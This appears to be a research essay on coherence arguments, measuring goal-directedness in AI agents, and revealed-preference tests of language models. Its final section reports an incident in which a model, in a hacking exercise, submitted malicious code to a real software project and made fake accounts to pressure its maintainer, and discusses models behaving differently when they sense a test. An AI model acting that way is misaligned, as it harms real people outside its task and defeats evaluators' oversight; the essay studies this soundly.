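In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected to inferring that an agent has goals from the fact that it maximizes utility. If utility may depend on the whole history of what the agent has seen and done, the same assignment of 1s and 0s makes any policy maximizing. A robot that only twitches is then a perfect utility maximizer, and nobody can exploit it, but it isn't trying to bring anything about. A small error in such a utility function also doesn't have to be catastrophic. If a designer accidentally assigns 1 instead of 0 to a history in which somebody stubs a toe, the worst result is a stubbed toe.

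*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces Shah's objection to two premises: any behaviour maximizes some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. It accepts the objection as technically sound but holds that Shah missed an important connection between coherence and goals. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) broadly agrees with Shah but treats the issue as more complex than he did.

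*There are no coherence theorems* disputes an earlier step, the claim that an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility risks choosing a strategy when another was certain to do at least as well and might do better. Dutch book arguments, which show how a bettor can be made to lose for certain, restrict only degrees of belief. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does concern preferences. It shows that an agent's preferences have an expected-utility representation if and only if they satisfy four axioms, including completeness and transitivity, but it doesn't show that an agent who violates the axioms will lose anything.

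Shah holds that every agent maximizes some utility function, and the critics of coherence theorems hold that some agents do not. These claims are compatible because they are about different sets of options. Maurice's preferences violate transitivity when the options are three holidays, but no behaviour can violate it when each option is a complete history.

The usual reply to Shah is that the interesting claim is not about utility functions over whole histories. It is that a capable agent will act as if it had a utility function over a restricted set of outcomes, such as the state of the world at later dates, regardless of what the agent did to get there. This claim rules out some behavior, as the two-state machine shows. But the coherence arguments do not justify the restriction, so its defenders need another reason to expect it.

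Training may be that reason. Developers often grade an agent on results, and a policy that runs in circles gets poor results. If they give a reward of 1 for each step spent in A, "always move" gets about half as much reward as "head for A", and training will tend to eliminate it. This argument is good where developers grade only the result, such as whether a program passes its tests. It is weaker where they also grade how the agent works, for example by penalizing it for lying to a customer even when the lie closes a sale. Shah thought people probably would build goal-directed agents, and denied only that a theorem showed they would.

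Grace argues that coherence still pushes agents towards goal-directed behaviour. In the two-state example, a machine whose utility depends on being in A but which sometimes moves to B would do better by its own standard if it stayed in A, whereas a machine whose utility depends on moving has nothing to correct. This suggests that coherence can make an agent more consistent in pursuing outcomes it already cares about, but gives an agent that cares only about its own actions no reason to start pursuing outcomes.

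An agent can care coherently about outcomes without being dangerous. The machine that heads for A satisfies every axiom and has no use for money or computing power. The argument for danger also requires that extra resources would improve the outcomes the agent cares about, that it has enough time to benefit from acquiring them, and that it cares little about the means it uses. These are claims about particular agents, and the axioms don't determine whether any of them is true.

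### Working back from behaviour to reward

Engineers might hope to discover an agent's goal through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the problem in 2000. They noted that a reward of zero everywhere, which is universal indifference again, fits any behaviour because it makes every policy optimal. They suggested choosing a reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by a wide margin. For the machine that heads for A, this excludes a = b.

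The machine's behaviour does not show what its reward is about. Suppose one engineer thinks the machine gets 1 for each step it spends in A, and another thinks it gets 0.9 for pressing "stay" in A or "move" in B. Either press puts the machine in A at the next step, and with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at the next step is worth 0.9 now. The two reward functions therefore give every policy the same total, apart from the reward for the starting state, which the machine cannot affect. Nobody could tell them apart from a record of behaviour in this world, although one concerns where the machine is and the other only which buttons it presses.

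The engineers could tell the two possible rewards apart by rewiring the controls, so that "stay" moves the machine and "move" keeps it in place. If the reward is for being in A, a machine whose model of the controls has been updated will press "move" in A. If the reward is for the buttons, it will still press "stay" in A, end up in B, and press "move" there forever.

Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that an experimenter can in principle identify an agent's goal by testing it in new environments. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that this assumes the agent observes everything relevant, maximizes perfectly and generalizes perfectly to every new environment, and that the experimenter is free to design those environments. They doubt that these assumptions hold for agents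 built on language models.

People do not maximize perfectly either, which creates a further difficulty. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) considers how to divide behaviour into a reward function and a planner, the process that turns the reward into actions. If the machine heads for A, it may be a competent planner with a reward for A. It may also be a perverse planner with a reward for B that always chooses the action its reward ranks lowest. Or it may have no reward and follow a fixed rule.

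All three of these explanations are simple, and the true explanation of a human being's behavior is likely to be more complicated, because it has to describe particular biases. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that choosing the simplest explanation cannot identify the true division, and that a wrong choice can lead to very bad decisions on the person's behalf. They propose adding normative assumptions that observation alone cannot supply, such as that someone who looks horrified after a choice has made a mistake. Their argument is close to Sen's argument about consistency, but it applies even when the options are fixed.

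Later work has made these limits more precise without removing them. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) show how ambiguous the reward remains under each of the most common models of how agents behave. They also state exactly how far the agent's real behaviour can depart from the model before the inferred reward is faulty. The remaining ambiguity does not matter if the same action is best under every reward that fits the behaviour, and an engineer can use such results to check whether this is so in the situation at hand.

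*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on what an observer can predict about an agent's behaviour in environments where nobody has yet seen it act. The paper assumes that the agent acts on a model of the world. The observer cannot see this model, which may be wrong. As in the case of Hutchison's investor, an observer who is free to attribute any beliefs to the agent can fit most actions to most goals.

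### Measuring how goal-directed an agent is

Another approach is to ask how well a proposed goal predicts what the agent does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, and can go left or right. Let utility be 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. They predict each action with a probability proportional to

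exp(β × expected utility),

where β represents how reliably the mouse pursues the cheese. At β = 0 the prediction is a coin toss, and as β grows it approaches certainty. The researcher chooses the β that predicts best, and the score is

average log probability of the actions taken − log(1/number of actions).

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best β is log 2, which predicts exactly 80%, and the score is

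0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 + log 2 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores log 2, or 0.69, and one that goes either way at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. The score therefore measures how strongly the mouse's behaviour depends on the cheese and doesn't distinguish a mouse that avoids cheese from Mindermann and Armstrong's perverse planner.

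If researchers do not know the utility function, they choose the variables it may depend on and take the highest score that any function of those variables achieves. This choice can decide the result. Suppose the two-state machine always moves, and its utility is the sum of fixed values for the states it visits. Any preference for A predicts half its moves well and the other half badly, so no value of β predicts better than a coin toss, and over an even number of moves the score is 0. If utility may depend on the machine's own actions, the same behaviour scores 0.69 per move, which is the maximum. MacDermott and colleagues point out that if the class of utility functions is flexible enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions. They avoid this by leaving actions out of the variables that utility may depend on.

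Their experiments show that excluding actions does not always recover the reward that produced the policy. In their grid, an agent earns 10 in the goal area, loses 10 on a cliff and loses 1 elsewhere, while wind sometimes blows it off course. As they widened the goal area from one square to four, the best policy's score for the true reward fell, because a larger area is easier to reach and reaching it is weaker evidence of trying. But the score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, and a goal of reaching only those squares predicted its path better than the true reward did.

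Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from problems of this kind that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of their examples, the maze contains no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way to pursue cheese as any other. This example poses little difficulty for measurement, because MacDermott and colleagues prove that an agent scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect. In another example, a mouse sees a second mouse walk away from the cheese and has to work out whether the second mouse is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move then depends on how the other reasons, and the calculations soon become unmanageable.

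Their most important objection concerns how finely to describe the goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They are right that this one run doesn't justify calling any of these *the* goal. The objection is weaker against measurement, because a researcher can test these possibilities by swapping the cheese for another piece or feeding the mouse first. Once the researcher has fixed the variables and the environment, two people who apply the measure to the same behaviour should get the same score.

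Researchers have since tried other ways of keeping the measure from fitting everything. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) draw reward functions at random, solve for a good policy for each, and record how often a given policy turns up. They then divide this by how often the same policy turns up when policies are drawn at random. In the two-state world, a random policy is "head for A" a quarter of the time. If we draw rewards for the two states at random, "head for A" is the best policy half the time, so its ratio is 2. "Always move" is never the best policy under these rewards, so its ratio is 0, but it can be the best policy if we draw rewards for state–action pairs instead. Xu and Rivera prefer sparse rewards, which are near zero almost everywhere, because an agent has to plan several steps ahead to reach them.

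Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, address a different problem, that an agent may fail because it lacks ability. They measure its abilities on separate subtasks, work out how well it could do by using them fully, and define goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) / (best result with its abilities − random result).

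Suppose an agent has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random pairs average 15 cm, and the agent's skill at measuring blocks should let it reach 18 cm. If its towers average 16.5 cm, it scores 0.5, because it achieves half of the possible gain. Most of the language models that Everitt and colleagues tested in early 2025 scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements. The researchers gave the models the goal, so the score shows how fully a model uses its abilities for that goal. A low score may mean that the model is pursuing a different one. A high score is not always desirable either. Everitt and colleagues note that making money is good, but not if it is done by fraud.

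Arghal and colleagues add evidence from inside the agent. They had a language model navigate a grid and trained probes, small programs that read information from a network's internal activity, to recover where the model located itself and the goal. The recovered maps were rough, but the model's moves broadly agreed with them. Such evidence limits the beliefs an observer can invent to explain an agent's behavior. If an agent walks away from the goal, the observer can check whether its internal map had the goal in the wrong place before suggesting that it wanted to go somewhere else.

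### What a goal claim has to state

A claim about an AI system's goal needs to specify which outcomes the goal concerns and which differences between them count. "It maximizes something" and "it maximizes a function of its own actions" both fit the machine that always moves, but "it tries to be in A, however it gets there" does not. For a language model, MacDermott and colleagues say it would not be very insightful to measure goal-directedness with respect to the text it produces. A more informative claim would be about something the text affects, such as whether a user buys a product.

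The claim also needs a time span. Suppose the engineer adds a third state, C, which is worth 3 a step, but the machine has to pass through k worthless steps to get there from A, where it earns 1 a step. Leaving A pays if

3γᵏ > 1.

The machine should set out if there are at most ten worthless steps when γ = 0.9, or at most one when γ = 0.5. In the original two-state world both machines head for A and stay there, so an observer could not tell that one of them would make a long detour. This matters for the argument about danger because acquiring resources is usually a detour.

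MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it must appear at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's. An engineer can therefore look for signs of a distant goal in a short record of the agent's behaviour. But steering towards a particular state tomorrow does not show that the agent has a goal for next week, since the machine with γ = 0.5 also heads for A.

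Finally, a claim about an agent's goal should predict what the agent will do in situations that its proponent did not use to infer that goal. Arghal and colleagues tested their agent in a grid where it needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal square. It picked up the key every time, which it would do whether it wanted only to reach the square or was also attracted to keys. When they removed the door, the key became useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. This doesn't establish that the agent wanted keys, because it may have misjudged what the key was for. Someone who thinks it did want keys should predict how many extra steps the agent will take to fetch one when the instructions state plainly that there is no door.

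## Revealed-preference tests of language models

When a person's choices conflict, a change in tastes can always explain the conflict. A researcher can rule out this explanation for a language model, because the model's weights, the numbers that determine its responses, stay the same until somebody retrains it. The researcher can also ask each question in a new session that contains no trace of the earlier ones. Any conflict between the model's choices must then come from chance or from a difference between the prompts, the texts the model received. The researcher therefore has to decide which differences between prompts make the same option count as two different options.

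### Fitting utilities to forced choices

Economists first tested language models with budget tasks. In 2023, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, to divide money between two goods in tasks about risk, time, other people's payoffs and food. The options were quantities of the goods, as in consumer theory. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, reports that the model's average Afriat efficiency score was above 0.997 in all four domains, higher than people score in similar experiments. He adds that tests with more goods and more budgets might be harder to pass.

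Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, replaced goods with descriptions of the world. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders. Then they fitted a statistical model in which the utility of each outcome x varies randomly around an average μₓ with variance σₓ². The probability of choosing x over y is

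Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues found cycles less than 1% of the time in the largest models. The fitted utilities also predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The researchers concluded that language models develop coherent value systems as they grow.

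"Utility Engineering" (Mazeika et al., 2025) treated an outcome as the same option regardless of its language, wording or position. There was good evidence for ignoring language and wording, at least for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, whose rankings changed little when the questions were translated or rephrased. Ignoring position was harder to defend, because when GPT-4o had no clear favourite, it often answered "A" whichever outcome had that label, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured "B".

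Mazeika and colleagues interpret a model's habit of answering "A" regardless of which option is listed first as a way of expressing indifference when the question doesn't offer that option. GPT-4o did this when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but in both orders it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. The researchers averaged the two orders, which turns "always A" into an even split, and found that the fitted utilities then predicted other choices much better. But averaging would also improve the predictions if the model gave a bonus to whatever came first, because the bonus would cancel out.

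Slightly improving one option could separate these explanations. Suppose GPT-4o also always answered "A" when choosing between $3,100 and the car, but took $3,100 over $3,000 whichever was listed first. If its ranking were transitive, it could not be indifferent between the car and each sum, because it would then be indifferent between the sums too. The coffee drinker who could not taste a single grain of sugar raises the same problem.

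Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, test models with improvements of this kind. They argue that a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed list of choices, and that the test should be whether the values extend to new cases. They took outcomes from the *Utility Engineering* list and wrote a ladder of seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. A ladder might run from a drug that briefly eases a disease to one that cures it. They kept 100 ladders and compared every version with the same 30 other outcomes, 20 times each, swapping the order of the options half the time. A better version should win against a given outcome at least as often as a worse one.

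OpenAI's GPT-5.4 met this condition for 41.3% of the combinations of ladder and rival when it answered immediately, and for 58.6% when it reasoned first. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini met it more often, for 54.1% and 74.3% respectively, so coherence did not always increase with size.

The condition is strict, because a single changed answer out of 20 can make a ladder fail. But it is also lenient, because a model that always answers "A" gives every version exactly half the wins and so passes on every ladder. Ajayi and colleagues therefore also measure whether the share of wins tends to rise. The failures still count against the broader claim about value systems, because a model's ranking of 500 fixed outcomes may contain almost no cycles and still predict its choices poorly when one outcome gets slightly better.

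### Twelve models choosing portfolios

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, used options that leave less to interpretation. Each option was an investment portfolio with a stated expected return and standard deviation, a measure of how much the return varies. Twelve models chose between portfolios by answering with a single letter, without reasoning first. A language model scores every possible next piece of text before it answers, and the score for "A" minus the score for "B" is the logarithm of the odds that it answers "A" rather than "B". Buchanan and Foster read these scores directly in seven models whose weights are public. For the other five, they relied mainly on repeated answers.

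They ran six diagnostics:

- **Completeness:** the model answers with one of the letters on offer.
- **Monotonicity:** it is more likely to choose a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk than one that is worse in both respects.
- **Continuity:** if one portfolio gradually changes from worse than another to better, the model's odds pass through even.
- **Transitivity:** its choices between pairs do not form a cycle.
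- **Reflexivity:** if both letters stand for the same portfolio, it is equally likely to choose either.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** adding a third portfolio that is worse than both of the others does not change the odds between them.

Every model scored 1.000 on monotonicity and continuity. Completeness was above 0.9 for all except Llama 3.1 (70B), which scored 0.758. The other results varied more:

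| Model | Transitivity | Reflexivity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.957 | 0.014 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.088 | 0.824 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.986 | 0.797 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.763 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
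| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 |

A model that chooses between two identical portfolios 60% to 40% gets a reflexivity score of 0.8, and one that always gives the same letter gets 0. A score of 0 is not by itself evidence of inconsistency, because an investor who sees the same portfolio listed twice gets it either way and may as well say "A" every time.

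The independence score is 2/(1 + k), where k is the factor by which the odds change. If adding a worse portfolio to the menu lowers the odds of choosing X over Y from 3:1 to 1:1, the score is 0.5. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 corresponds to a change of about fifteenfold. Even a change that large need not reverse a choice, since X would still be chosen more often if the odds fell from 30:1 to 2:1. The low scores contradict a theory stronger than WARP, in which each portfolio has a fixed utility and the odds depend only on the difference between two utilities. Buchanan and Foster therefore say that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not.

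They also say that the reflexivity and independence scores are strongly correlated, which would suggest a common cause. But the correlation across the twelve models is only about 0.24. Gemma 2 treats identical portfolios fairly evenly but has one of the lowest independence scores, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite treats them unevenly but has a high independence score.

The high transitivity scores need a qualification too, because Buchanan and Foster removed the effect of position before calculating them. Suppose the score for "A" is 3 higher than for "B" when X is listed first, and 1 higher when Y is listed first. The model most often answers "A" both times, so it usually takes X in one order and Y in the other. The correction gives X an advantage of

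½(3 − 1) = 1

and treats the remaining 2 as an effect of position. The test then records a preference for X. A model could therefore score 1.000 on transitivity although its answers reverse whenever the portfolios swap places.

In an appendix, Buchanan and Foster count how often a portfolio's position decided the choice in the seven models with public weights. When one portfolio had a higher return and a lower risk, position decided none of the 1,260 choices. When one had a higher return but a higher risk, position decided 14% of choices, and when the two had about the same estimated utility, it decided 42%. These figures conflict with a remark in the main text that position matters only when the portfolios are exactly the same. Indifference could explain most of the 42%, but it is less convincing as an explanation for all of the 14%.

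### Whether position is part of the option

A model might choose portfolio X when X comes first and portfolio Y when Y comes first. If the options are just the portfolios, the model has reversed its choice and violates WARP unless it is indifferent between them. If each option also includes the portfolio's position, the model has chosen "X first" over "Y second" and "Y first" over "X second". These are four different options, so the two choices don't conflict.

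The effect on the theory's content is easy to count. With three portfolios, there are six ways to present a pair in order and 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns of choice. Suppose the model is never indifferent:

| What can affect the ranking | Patterns allowed out of 64 |
|---|---|
| The portfolio only | 6 |
| The portfolio, and a fixed bonus or penalty for coming first | 32 |
| Each combination of portfolio and position separately | 62 |

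In the two patterns that the last description excludes, the model ignores position completely and its choices form a cycle. A model that always answers "A" passes the test.

The fixed-bonus hypothesis is more informative. A fixed bonus can change a close choice but not a lopsided one, so if position decides between the best and worst of three portfolios, it must also decide between each of them and the middle one. The rise from 0% to 14% to 42% as the portfolios get closer fits this hypothesis. But the bonus is not always fixed. For Qwen 3 (8B), Buchanan and Foster estimated a bonus of 0.30 for the first position on one set of menus and a penalty of 0.97 on another set drawn from the same range of portfolios.

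Buchanan and Foster have a good reason not to treat position as part of the option, because an investor receives the same portfolio whatever letter it had. By Broome's principle, the letter is no reason for a preference. Someone could reply that people often list their recommendation first, so the order carries information, as the frogs' legs did for the diner. A researcher could check this by telling the model that a computer had shuffled the list. If the effect of position remained, that explanation would be much less plausible.

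Wording raises the same problem. Buchanan and Foster describe each model's attitude to risk with the utility function

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in per cent, and a higher β means more caution. Their estimates of β run from 0.003 to 0.011. Take one portfolio with a return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, and another with 6% and 15%. With β = 0.003 their values are 7.0 and 5.2, so the model takes the riskier one, but with β = 0.011 they are −1.0 and 3.1, so it takes the safer one. Ministral 3 was the most cautious model, at 0.011, but its estimate fell to 0.004 when the same figures appeared in a compact table, and at that value it should take the riskier portfolio. A client who wants to know how cautious Ministral is would have to say how the question will look.

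When Buchanan and Foster let four of the smaller models reason before answering, the effect of position grew in all four, though in one of them it also switched from favouring the first position to favouring the second. In Llama 3.1 (8B), coming first was worth about 4.5 units of V without reasoning and about 14 with it. Ajayi and colleagues found that reasoning made GPT-5.4 more coherent, which is compatible with this result because they averaged over both orders and so removed most of the position effect.

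### Training models to pass

Andrews proposes using the axioms both to evaluate models and to train them, which doesn't require anyone to say which answers are right. A researcher generates budgets, asks the model to spend them, and imposes a penalty of one minus the Afriat efficiency score of its answers. By Afriat's theorem, if the answers satisfy GARP, the consistency test for purchases, then some utility function that always values more goods explains them, so no other test could rule one out. A perfect efficiency score does not quite guarantee GARP, but Andrews proves that the exceptions have probability zero when prices are drawn randomly.

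To use the method, a researcher must decide which answers should agree. Andrews would penalize a model that answers differently when the same problem is reworded or reordered. But he would test consistency only within one assigned role, such as a weather forecaster, because it is not clear that a model's answers in different roles should agree. In effect, he includes the role in the description of an option but not the wording. Both decisions seem reasonable for a model that acts for different clients, but neither follows from Afriat's theorem.

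Buchanan and Foster had to make such decisions explicitly when they trained Llama 3.1 (8B) to have a particular attitude to risk. They first trained it to match the differences in utility implied by a chosen β. This worked for β, but the independence score fell from 0.920 to 0.587 for a cautious target and to 0.355 for a nearly risk-neutral one. The model had learned the right odds for pairs, but adding a useless third portfolio changed them. They then added penalties for favouring a position, for changing the odds when a worse portfolio appears, and for cycles. The independence scores rose to 0.800 and 0.948, and both reflexivity scores were above 0.98.

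The trained models passed the diagnostics on menus that were not used in training. With targets for β of 0.0045 and 0.0001, the estimates were 0.00456 and 0.00009. This is good evidence that the training carried over to new portfolios. It does not show that the original model had a hidden preference of this kind, since the researchers supplied it, or that the cautious version would also be cautious about buying insurance. The two versions also have very different attitudes to risk, so a client could not choose between them just because they did well on the diagnostics. Andrews notes more generally that a model could satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs and aims.

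Consistent choices can also serve as training data. In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) trained Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts series of numbers rather than writing text, on the choices of 50,000 simulated shoppers. The simulation picked each shopper's baskets at random and rejected any that would violate GARP. The trained model then forecast the choices of 154 real people in an experiment with three goods. Its error was 31% lower than the original Chronos-2's for the next choice and 17–18% lower over the next five to 15 choices.

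Only 20 of the 154 people satisfied GARP, so most of them did not maximize a single utility function. Training the forecaster on simulated shoppers who did still improved its forecasts. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from GARP, because Aguiar and Kashaev compare their forecaster with the original Chronos-2 and with random baskets, but not with a version trained on simulated shoppers who spend the same budgets and violate GARP. Some of the improvement may come from learning that people spend the whole budget, so that buying more of one good leaves less for the others. The forecaster makes no choices of its own, so its success does not show that it has preferences.

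### Whether "being tested" is part of the option

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model had internet access, that its usual cyber safeguards were off, and that in nine of 43 runs it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

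A defender of the model could say that it believed the maintainer was part of the simulation. Attacking a simulated person and attacking a real person should count as different options, because only the second can hurt anybody. But this defense depends on what the model believed, which we can't infer from the attack alone.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of those beliefs by replaying the exercise in simulated copies. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. In some replays, the researchers changed one stated fact, telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the exercise. This did not lower the rate of attacks. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would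 harm real people.

If Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought its targets were simulated, convincing it that they were real should have made attacks rarer. Perhaps it did not believe what the researchers told it. Its answers to the direct questions suggest that it did, although a direct question may prompt a model to consider something that it does not consider during the task. The more natural reading is that whether a target was real or simulated had little effect on what the model did. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

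A model can be tested without its target being simulated. In the July exercise, the model was being tested but the maintainer was real. Being tested is no reason to treat a real person better or worse, so by Broome's principle the same action towards that person should count as one option whether or not the model is being tested. An engineer who wants to predict the model's behaviour must still count it as two options if the model responds to the difference.

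AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Researchers could check by keeping the target the same and varying only the signs of a test. If attacks became more common as those signs disappeared, good test results would be weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary work.

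Researchers cannot compare a model's choices on the same task inside and outside a test, because every replay is itself a test and they can change only what the model sees. Records of ordinary use would supply cases that are not tests, but the tasks and the people in them would also be different.
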